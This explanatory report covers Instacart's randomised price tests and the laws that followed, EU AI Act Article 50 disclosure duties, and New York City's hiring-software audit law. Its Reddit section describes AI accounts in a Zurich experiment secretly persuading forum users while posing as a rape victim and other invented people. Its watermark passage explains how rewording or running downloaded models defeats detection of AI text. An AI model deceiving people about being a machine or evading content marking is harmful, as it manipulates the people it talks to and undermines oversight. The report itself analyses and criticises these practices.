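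The volunteers were not a representative sample of Americans or of Instacart's customers. This limits any estimate of how many customers paid extra, but it hardly affects the finding that one store sold the same eggs at five prices.

### Where the $1,200 comes from

The figure that made headlines was a possible cost of $1,200 a year for a family of four. The investigators took Instacart's own estimate that groceries cost $363 per person per month, and applied the 7%:

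$$363 \times 4 \times 12 = 17{,}424, \qquad 0.07 \times 17{,}424 \approx 1{,}220$$

The arithmetic is right, but the 7% appears to be the difference between the cheapest and the most expensive basket. The $1,200 therefore compares a family that always gets the highest prices for a year with one that always gets the lowest. Groundwork's summary fairly describes this as a "cost swing", but it is not fair to say, as Groundwork later does, that a household exposed to average fluctuations will spend an extra $1,200.

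How much extra the average shopper pays depends on how many people get each price list. In North Canton, nearly 63% saw one of the two lowest totals, 21% saw $87.91 and 13% saw the highest. The average there works out to about 2% more than the cheapest basket, or about $340 a year. In Seattle, only 8% got the cheapest basket, and the average was probably 4% to 8% above it.

The lowest total may also be the wrong comparison. Instacart says its tests moved some prices above the earlier price and others below it. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest price in the test. If $4.89 was the ordinary price, the test gave the other shoppers a discount and raised nobody's price. Instacart's claim that most customers see the standard price would then be compatible with the investigators' finding that 92% would have paid more than the lowest total. *Same Cart Different Price*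 (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a set of slides for a United Nations working group, presents that finding as a rebuttal of Instacart's claim. The slides also leave out that the 92% comes from the Seattle store alone. The online tests averaged about 45 usable submissions each, so the 8% who got the lowest total were probably three or four people.

Nobody outside Instacart knows how long a shopper kept the same price list. If the software assigned a new list at random every week, higher and lower prices would mostly even out over a year, but not if it tied a list to an account for months. The investigators tested each store only once, so they could not tell which it did. Instacart called the projection "completely wrong", partly because it stretched short tests over a year. That objection is reasonable, but Instacart gave no figure of its own, although it was far better placed to calculate one.

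### Random draw or personal data

Instacart says that it assigned customers to groups at random and that neither it nor its partners used personal, demographic or individual behavioural data to set item prices. This fits the investigators' analysis, which checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained the prices and found only small differences that could easily be chance. People in the same room also got different prices, so physical location did not explain those differences.

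This is decent evidence against crude discrimination by age or income. It is weaker evidence against subtler kinds, because the sample was small, the researchers had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests, and software could use facts they never asked about, such as how often someone had bought a product before.

Gardner and Gedye counter Instacart's denial with patents, held by Instacart or Eversight, that refer to purchase history, age, gender, household size and income, and to sorting customers into "subpopulations". Instacart explained that patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality", which is a believable account of how companies write them. A patent shows that a company thought of a method and wanted to own it, but it is weak evidence that the company used the method.

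A better outside test could use pairs of accounts that differ in only one respect, such as whether they have a long history of buying expensive coffee. Consistent price differences between the paired accounts would be strong evidence of personalised pricing. If there were none, the result would apply only to the traits the testers had varied. Only someone who can read the assignment program and its records can confirm that the draw was random. The program for a random draw is very simple, but outsiders cannot check it because the company keeps it secret.

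The investigation gave people a reason not to rely on Instacart's word alone. The company had said that retailers set and control their prices on its app. Target then told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be. Its assurance that retailers set prices therefore had a large exception, though this doesn't show that its denial about personal data was false.

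The denial also covers only item prices. Instacart told the investigators that brands advertising on the app "may use behavioral data" for discounts and promotions, which affect what a shopper pays. Volunteers in the Seattle test saw different advertised discounts on the same product. They all saw one brand of saltines at $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69.

### How the tests ended

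The investigators published on 9 December 2025. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* recounts the next two weeks, in which at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Reuters reported on 17 December that the FTC had opened an investigation. On 22 December Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately. Families shopping at the same store at the same time would now see the same prices, it said, though prices could still differ between stores. Retailers and brands can also still test discounts. (A $60 million settlement between Instacart and the FTC that same month concerned delivery and membership fees, not the price tests.)

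Publicity thus ended the tests before any regulator had ruled on them, but it did not settle the question of personal data. Officials have since asked for the records that the volunteers could not see. In January 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, demanded Instacart's pricing agreements with retailers and brands. Godoy (2026) reports that she also demanded an explanation of how the company chose customers for the experiments. In March the House Oversight Committee (2026) opened an inquiry with letters to Instacart, Uber, Lyft and two travel companies.

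In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Walmart and Delta, to document the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices. They had 45 days to answer, and the FTC can ask a court to compel them. Faye James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, notes that the orders are part of a market study and are not a finding that anyone broke the law. The FTC gave no public timetable for results.

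### New York's notice

New York had already passed its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act when the volunteers went shopping, but the law took effect only in November 2025, after a federal court rejected a free-speech challenge. A company that uses a shopper's personal data to set a price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" at or near the price. The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* reports that the court found this statement "plainly factual".

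New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* exempts insurers and many financial institutions, both of which have long used personal data to set prices. It also exempts discounts below the agreed price of an existing subscription and lets taxi and ride-hailing firms use location data to calculate a fare from distance and time. The attorney general must first send a company a letter with a deadline to comply. If the company continues the violation, a court can order it to stop and fine it up to $1,000 per violation. A company that leaves out the notice can therefore wait for the letter, comply, and pay nothing under this law.

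The law probably would not have covered random tests. It applies to "dynamic pricing set by an algorithm that uses personal data", and defines dynamic pricing as pricing that "fluctuates dependent on conditions". A random draw uses nothing about a shopper's habits or income. But the law's definition of personal data includes almost any data that could be linked to a specific person or device, and testing software usually has to record which account or device belongs to which group. The attorney general could argue that this record is personal data and that the price depends on it. Instacart could answer that the record only stores the result of the draw. Instacart's reading seems closer to the law's purpose, and the required notice would mislead a shopper whose price was set at random.

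If Instacart has described its tests correctly, the September volunteers would probably have seen no notice even with the law in force. A price without a notice may come from a store that uses no personal data, from a random test, or from a company that is breaking the law, and the shopper cannot tell which.

Even where a notice appears, it gives a shopper little useful information. Groundwork and Consumer Reports object that it omits which data the company used and whether the data raised or lowered the price, and that it is unclear what a shopper could do about it. They allow that notices might show researchers and enforcers where to look, but that works only if companies display them properly. Letitia James said that Instacart's disclosures were "buried on a page only accessible by clicking on fine print text". According to MediaPost's *New York AG Questions Instacart Over Pricing*, her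 office found none on the pages that displayed prices. Instacart says it complies fully.

In a September 2025 Consumer Reports survey, 72% of people who had used Instacart in the past year objected to its charging some customers more than others, whatever the reason. This does not show that they would change stores if they saw a notice. Researchers could test the notice with the kind of experiment that grocery apps know how to run, by showing it to a random half of an app's customers and counting how many compare prices elsewhere.

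The FTC also favours disclosure. In August 2026 it proposed a policy under which hiding the use of personal data to set a price could count as unfair or deceptive. Fortune (2026) quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that people who see a listed price "expect it to be the same price that everyone else sees". Random price tests equally violate that expectation, but the proposal does not cover them because it defines personalised pricing as using personal data to estimate what an individual will spend.

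### Maryland's ban

Maryland has gone further for groceries with its Protection from Predatory Pricing Act, which took effect on 1 October 2026. PYMNTS's *Maryland’s Personalized Pricing Ban Marks Shift From Disclosure to Prohibition* (2026) calls it the first outright state ban on certain personalised grocery prices to come into force. CBS News' *New Maryland law aims to prevent instant grocery price changes in stores* says the Act prohibits dynamic pricing as well as pricing based on surveillance data.

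Other places are following with bans. New Jersey's governor signed one covering groceries in July, and Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York City's council has approved one covering goods and services generally. New York State's legislature voted for a ban in June, a year after requiring the notice. Clark (2026) reports in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* that the bill was still awaiting the governor's decision on 19 November, and that business groups were urging a veto while the attorney general's office opposed them.

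A ban spares shoppers from reading notices and acting on them, but it can also remove prices that help people. Suppose a product costs a store $3, and one customer would pay $6 for it and another only $4. With a single price, the store earns most by charging $6, and the second customer doesn't buy it. With personal prices, she gets it for $4. But if the first customer would pay only $4.50, the most profitable single price is $4, and personal pricing only makes him pay 50 cents more. People who are willing to pay more also aren't always richer. Instacart said on its website that retailers could target offers by how close a customer is to a competing store, and someone with no other shop nearby may pay more because she has to.

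Discounts make a ban hard to write. A store that wants to charge some people $5 and others $4 can list the product at $5 for everyone and send a $1 coupon to the shoppers its software predicts the store would otherwise lose. A federal bill introduced in July 2025 would ban individual prices based on personal data but exempt loyalty programmes and other broad discounts. A ban without such an exemption would outlaw ordinary store cards, but a loose exemption would let retailers move personalised pricing into coupons.

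Bans on prices based on personal data or changing demand would struggle to cover random price tests, and enforcing them requires access to the company's records. A simpler rule would require one price for the same item at the same store at the same time, which is what Instacart promised in December 2025. Volunteers could check compliance by comparing screenshots, without knowing how the software works. The rule would stop harmless experiments along with harmful ones, but retailers could still test different prices at different stores.

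## AI accounts on Reddit and the duty to say that a machine is speaking

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on Reddit, a website where volunteers moderate thousands of discussion forums. Nobody told those people that the replies came from AI. Unlike Instacart's customers, who could compare screens, someone reading a comment has nothing to compare it with. Since August 2026 the European Union has required most systems that talk to people to reveal that they are AI, although the law would probably have exempted this experiment.

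### How the accounts argued

The researchers chose r/changemyview, a forum with nearly four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta", so the forum keeps a public record of who persuaded whom. Many earlier experiments relied instead on paid participants who knew that researchers were observing them.

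*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes the procedure. A program first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, since the models might not know about them. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three groups:

- In the generic group, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised group, a model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
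- In the community-aligned group, the replies came from a model that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

The software wrote 16 replies to each post, and another model picked one by comparing them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay, often about 15 minutes.

The AI accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement, according to NBC 6's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage*. One account, posing as a person, argued against the view that AI should never interact with humans on social media. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, according to the instructions published in 404 Media's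 *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### What the draft found

| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personalised comments did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters. But profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made almost no measurable difference, since the generic comments did nearly as well.

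The comparison with humans is less reliable than it looks in the table. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, excluding posts that were later deleted. If people who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. The human figure also averages everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote a quick line, while the AI accounts posted the best of 16 attempts. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, or about 8%. That count may include several comments from one conversation, so it doesn't refute the higher rates, but the rate depends heavily on what is counted.

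The invented identities are a bigger problem. A comment that begins "as a survivor" may persuade people who would have been unmoved by the same argument from a stranger, and the draft does not report separate results for comments with a false life story. Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from lying, which a human could also do. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the researchers did not control for other bots, so some of the authors the AI persuaded may have been bots too. A delta also shows only that an author reported a change of mind that day.

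Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts by reanalysing the data. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers abandoned plans to publish the results and permanently stopped using the dataset. The draft is decent evidence that AI models from 2024 could win arguments on a real forum, but its claim that they were up to six times as persuasive as people deserves little weight.

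The draft also says that members never raised the concern that AI wrote the comments. But *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 original accounts within two weeks, so other members could no longer see their posts. The other 13 kept posting. A platform can also look at how an account behaves, while members have little besides the text.

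### The objections and the university's response

The moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025, after hearing from the researchers. Their forum bans undisclosed AI, and Reddit bans deceptive impersonation. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to stop publication, which they argued would encourage more experiments on people who had not consented. They did not oppose research as such. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) notes that they pointed to earlier studies they had helped with, and that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

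The researchers replied that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that malicious actors would not ask permission. Both points are true and are a reason not to warn each member in advance, but they do not explain why the researchers failed to consult the moderators, who say they would have refused. The study also did not require a fictional rape victim. The researchers said that a review of the comments the moderators had flagged found nothing harmful or deceptive "other than the potential ethical issue of impersonation itself", but that is a large exception because impersonation is a form of deception.

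A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also say the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" in the approved plan to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

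The university at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Within days of the moderators' announcement, it said the researchers had decided not to publish, and that the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The committee had asked the right questions a year earlier but had no power to require answers. The researchers apologised. Swissinfo reported a data protection official, Blonski, was also concerned about the profiling of Reddit users.

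### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has required disclosure of AI since 2 August 2026. Some of the duties fall on deployers and others on developers, which the Act calls "providers". Providers include companies that put their own name on a system someone else built for them.

| What the AI does | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Main exemptions |
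|---|---|---|---|
| Interacts directly with people | Developer | Make sure people know it is AI, at the latest when the interaction starts | Cases where this is obvious |
| Generates text, images, audio or video | Developer | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Help with standard editing |
| Recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data, such as their faces | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it that it is operating | Private use |
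| Produces a deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial | Private use, with a lighter duty for art and satire |
| Writes published text informing the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text | Private use, and text under human review and editorial responsibility |

Every row also has some exemption for law enforcement. The law, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, judges what is "obvious" from the viewpoint of someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". A developer would benefit from assuming that this person is very observant, because it would then have to tell people less. In *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's answers to common questions, officials say that the exemption for obvious cases should be read narrowly.

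A deepfake, under the Act, is an image, recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The deployer has to add a label that people can see or hear, and cannot rely on the developer's hidden mark. But someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons and spreads it on social media does not have to label it. A news site can leave its AI-written articles unlabelled if a person with relevant knowledge has examined their substance, not just corrected the spelling, and someone is legally responsible for publishing them. The emotion recognition duty is also limited. A shop that scans its customers' faces for signs of annoyance has to say that the system is running, but not what it is for.

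National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The Act would not necessarily have required disclosure in the Zurich experiment, because it excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), for example, researchers who test whether people can tell a talking AI from a human do not have to disclose the AI. The Zurich team could have argued that its experiment was also exempt. Ethical standards and data protection law still apply to such research, which leaves much of the responsibility with ethics committees.

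A company or political campaign that ran the same accounts in the EU would have to disclose that they were AI, because the guidelines cover bots on social networks. The Zurich researchers approved every comment, and a company or campaign might have an employee do the same to avoid disclosure. The guidelines exempt AI text that people have properly reviewed and sent as "the main interlocutors", but the mere possibility of human review is not enough. Courts may have to decide how much a person must do to qualify as the main interlocutor.

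### How marking works and where it gets lost

Developers can mark generated content with metadata, a watermark or both. Metadata is information stored with an image or recording, such as which program made it and when. The developer can sign the metadata cryptographically, so that anyone can check whether it has been altered. This works well as long as the metadata stays with the file. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites remove it when people upload pictures. Text also loses its metadata when someone pastes it into a comment box.

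A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. In a picture, it consists of changes to the pixels too small for people to see. In text, it lies in the choice of words. One common design uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each new word, and makes the model favour green words slightly. A human writer doesn't know the lists and picks green about half the time. The detector, which has the key, counts the green words $g$ among all $T$ words and calculates how far the count is from chance:

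$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

Suppose a 200-word comment has 140 green words. Chance would give about 100, so $z$ is 5.7, a score that roughly one human comment in 100 million would reach. If someone rewords the comment and the count falls to 120, $z$ drops to 2.8, which about three human comments in a thousand would reach. On r/changemyview, which had around 7,000 posts a day, a detector that flagged every score of 2.8 or higher would wrongly accuse about 20 people daily. Shorter comments also score lower, so a 50-word comment with the same 70% share of green words scores only 2.8.

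Watermarks also depend on the developer's cooperation. Article 50 covers open-source systems, but anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers can usually switch off the watermarking. Llama 3.1, one of the models behind the Reddit accounts, was available for download. Each developer may also use its own key, so someone checking a comment may have to try several detectors.

The Act requires marks to be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". It puts no duty on platforms that only pass content on, though the European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks. A mark can therefore disappear on the platform where the public sees the content. Developers can show how they comply by signing a code of practice, which the Commission has judged adequate, but Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that signing is voluntary and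 not conclusive evidence of compliance. Generative systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output, so it is too early to know how much of the marking survives in practice.

### What labels do to readers and writers

Telling readers that AI wrote a message may not make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those shown a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions shifted, how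 accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

An AI label might even make an argument more persuasive. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes Stanford research suggesting that people may listen to an argument from AI that they would ignore from a person.

Labels can still be useful when a comment relies on personal testimony. "I was raped, and I disagree with you" gives a reader a reason to think again only if it is true, and a label saying that AI wrote the comment would take that reason away. A sound argument for paying student athletes is equally sound whoever wrote it, so readers have no obvious reason to discount it. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues tested policy arguments attributed to experts, so it doesn't show how labels would have affected readers' responses to the personal histories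 that the Zurich accounts invented.

Labels seem to affect what people think of whoever uses the AI. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, managers, analysts, designers and others, some of whom disclosed that they had used AI. Those who disclosed it were consistently trusted less. In one experiment, students' trust in a professor was about 16% lower if the professor admitted grading with AI. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

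This gives anyone who uses AI a reason to keep quiet, at least if they are unlikely to be caught. Let $d$ be the trust lost by disclosing, $e$ the larger amount lost by being exposed, and $q$ the chance of exposure. Silence costs less on average when

$$q \times e < d$$

If exposure lost a writer one and a half times as much trust as disclosure, staying silent would lose less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure was below two-thirds. Readers are poor at detecting AI text, so the real chance may be far lower. Honest writers then lose trust by labelling their AI text, while dishonest writers benefit from readers who assume that unlabelled text is human.

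A fine makes getting caught more expensive, but it does little if nobody can detect the breach, so the weaknesses of watermarks matter for the other duties too. Article 50's exemption for reviewed text makes better use of incentives. A publisher that fears the label can avoid it by paying a competent person to check what the AI wrote, and readers would probably gain more from the checking than from the label.

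### AI that never speaks

Article 50 mostly concerns AI that talks to people or makes things for them to read, watch or hear. The European Commission says the duty to reveal an interaction with AI does not cover recommender systems, spam filters, simple route planners or software that supports decisions in the background. A filter can therefore hide a person's email, one model can rank their feed and another can set the price they pay, all without a notice under Article 50. New York requires a notice for some prices set by algorithms, but Article 50 does not.

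The Act separately requires notice when high-risk AI helps make decisions about people, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. For now, the duty to give notice is strongest for chatbots, the kind of AI that Americans in Pew's 2026 survey already thought of first. An applicant rejected by a ranking program never interacts with the program, so Article 50 gives her no right to learn that it exists.

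## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City offers that applicant more than Article 50 does. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to pay for a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and tell candidates about the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the world's first law to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Few employers have published an audit, and nobody knows how many were required to.

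### How software sorts applicants

Suppose 600 people apply for a job. The employer's software may first reject everyone who gives the wrong answer to a set question, such as whether they have a driving licence. A model may then score each remaining résumé by comparing it with the job description or with the résumés of people the firm hired before. The recruiter opens the list, sorted from highest score to lowest, reads 50 applications and invites eight people to interview.

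The recruiter stopped reading before reaching the woman in 400th place, so neither the recruiter nor the software ever decided to reject her. She receives the same polite email as the 42 people whose applications the recruiter read and turned down. The email comes from the employer, gives no score and does not name the developer.

### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, but only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that software meets this test under the city's rules if the employer does any of the following:

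- relies on the software's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors

An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight is therefore outside the law. The recruiter with 600 applications might say she gives the score the same weight as experience and education. That may be true of the 50 applications she read, but for hundreds of others only the score counted. The city's guidance also excludes software that searches for people who have not applied for the job.

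A covered employer must commission an audit every year from someone who had no part in developing, selling or using the software and has no financial interest in the employer or developer. It can instead rely on an audit the developer commissioned. It must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software on them. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the software assesses. DLA Piper says the notice must also tell candidates of a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to offer one.

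The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day for skipping the audit or the notices. An employer whose audit shows a large difference between groups can publish the results and keep using the software, although the results might help someone sue for discrimination under other laws.

### What the impact ratio shows

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

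$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

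The auditor can calculate the ratio without understanding the model, and the ratio can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see. But it does not show why the pattern exists. More of the men may have had a licence that the job requires, or the model may have learned to copy past recruiters who preferred men. The difference could also be due to chance. If the software had no tendency to favour either sex, a difference this large would still occur in about 7% of samples of 100 men and 100 women, but almost never in samples of 1,000 of each.

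Software can have a good ratio and still be bad at choosing employees. A lottery with enough applicants would have a ratio close to 1.00. An employer could also raise the ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 by selecting 35 men instead of 40, without selecting any more women.

The ratio can also miss a large difference at the point where it matters. If the software only gives scores, the city's rules tell the auditor to count how many people in each group score above the median, the score that divides the applicants into two equal halves. Few employers interview half their applicants. In this invented example, the employer interviews the top 100 of 2,000:

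| | Men | Women | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Score above the median | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Score in the top 100 | 80 (8%) | 20 (2%) | 0.25 |

The published ratio would be a perfect 1.00, yet men would be four times as likely as women to get an interview.

The law leaves out age and disability. A program that put everyone over 50 at the bottom of the list could still have excellent ratios for sex and race. Adding age would be easy where employers have applicants' dates of birth. Disability is harder, because disabilities differ so much and many applicants don't disclose them. A single ratio for all disabled people could hide a program that fails only those with a speech impairment, so it would be better to have people with particular disabilities try the software.

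Applicants who don't state their sex or race also drop out of the calculation. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups among the problems they encountered. They work for Eticas, which developed software to automate these audits, so they have both a stake in the subject and practical experience of it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same program quite differently.

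### 391 employers and 18 audits

Very few audits appeared at first. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* finding results from five companies about two months after the law took effect. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 in the first six months.

In the most systematic search, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look through the websites and job listings of 391 employers, as an applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit that the students could find.

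The study does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such software, may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its software does not "substantially assist" its decisions, or may be knowingly ignoring the law. Someone checking the employer's website cannot tell which is true. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a search that finds nothing can prove neither compliance nor a breach.

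Employers decide for themselves which of these descriptions fits them, and they do not have to tell anyone or give reasons. They also have a motive to claim they are exempt. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 gives evidence to anyone who might sue it, while one that publishes nothing risks a fine only if the city finds out. Nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 0.80. Perhaps most hiring software does well on this measure, but employers with bad results may also have chosen not to publish them. The published audits alone can't show which explanation is right.

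The city could require every large employer to file a short statement each year and treat failure to file as a violation, so that an employer's silence would be informative. The employer would say that it uses no hiring software, uses software covered by the law, or uses software it considers exempt, and in the last case explain why. An inspector could then check a sample of the statements.

### The state's audit of the city

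The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

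In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI, a consulting firm that sells bias audits. The Comptroller's auditors interviewed officials, read the department's policies and complaint records, and tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general helpline.

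The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). One reason may be that complaints were misdirected. DLA Piper reports that 75% of test calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a perfect helpline would probably have received few calls because of the awareness gap.

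The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and the way companies published the results. No one has fully investigated these potential violations, and some companies may account for more than one. All 32 companies were on the list because researchers or campaigners had found their published audits. The department therefore missed most of the apparent problems even among employers that were making at least some visible effort.

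In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. That reassurance is worth little because the department relied on complaints to find violations, and most test complaints did not reach it. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of published audits, and more use of the city's technology office, whose experts it had seldom consulted. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

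The city has since changed its mayor and commissioner. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, says that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. Levine spoke at a City Council hearing on AI in October 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. A bill introduced in May would create an office in the department to receive complaints about AI. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such software affects employees.

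These changes give the department a better chance of enforcing the law, but it does not appear to have announced any fines under the law. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still discussed what would happen "if" the department carried out the recommendations.

Connecticut has adopted parts of New York's law but not its audit requirement. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell candidates the software's name and purpose, which personal data it analyses and where the data came from. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have made employers state the main reasons for a rejection. Courts may consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, which gives employers some reason to test but doesn't require them to publish the results.

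### What a lawsuit can uncover

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that Local Law 144 lets it keep private. During discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence, each can demand documents, data and testimony from the other, and a judge can enforce the demand.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software and was rejected every time. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that the rejection was automated, but a simple question about qualifications could have rejected him as quickly as a ranking model.

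Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them up. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) treats such supplier chains as a general problem for measuring bias in hiring software and deciding who must answer for it.

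In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, provisionally allowed people to join Mobley's age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. That summer she ordered Workday to provide a list, which no applicant could have compiled, of the customers that had switched on features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. New York's audits do not cover age or disability.

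On 10 November Workday asked the judge to refuse the classes and break up the existing age group, whose members would then have to sue one by one. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the group. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date, four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

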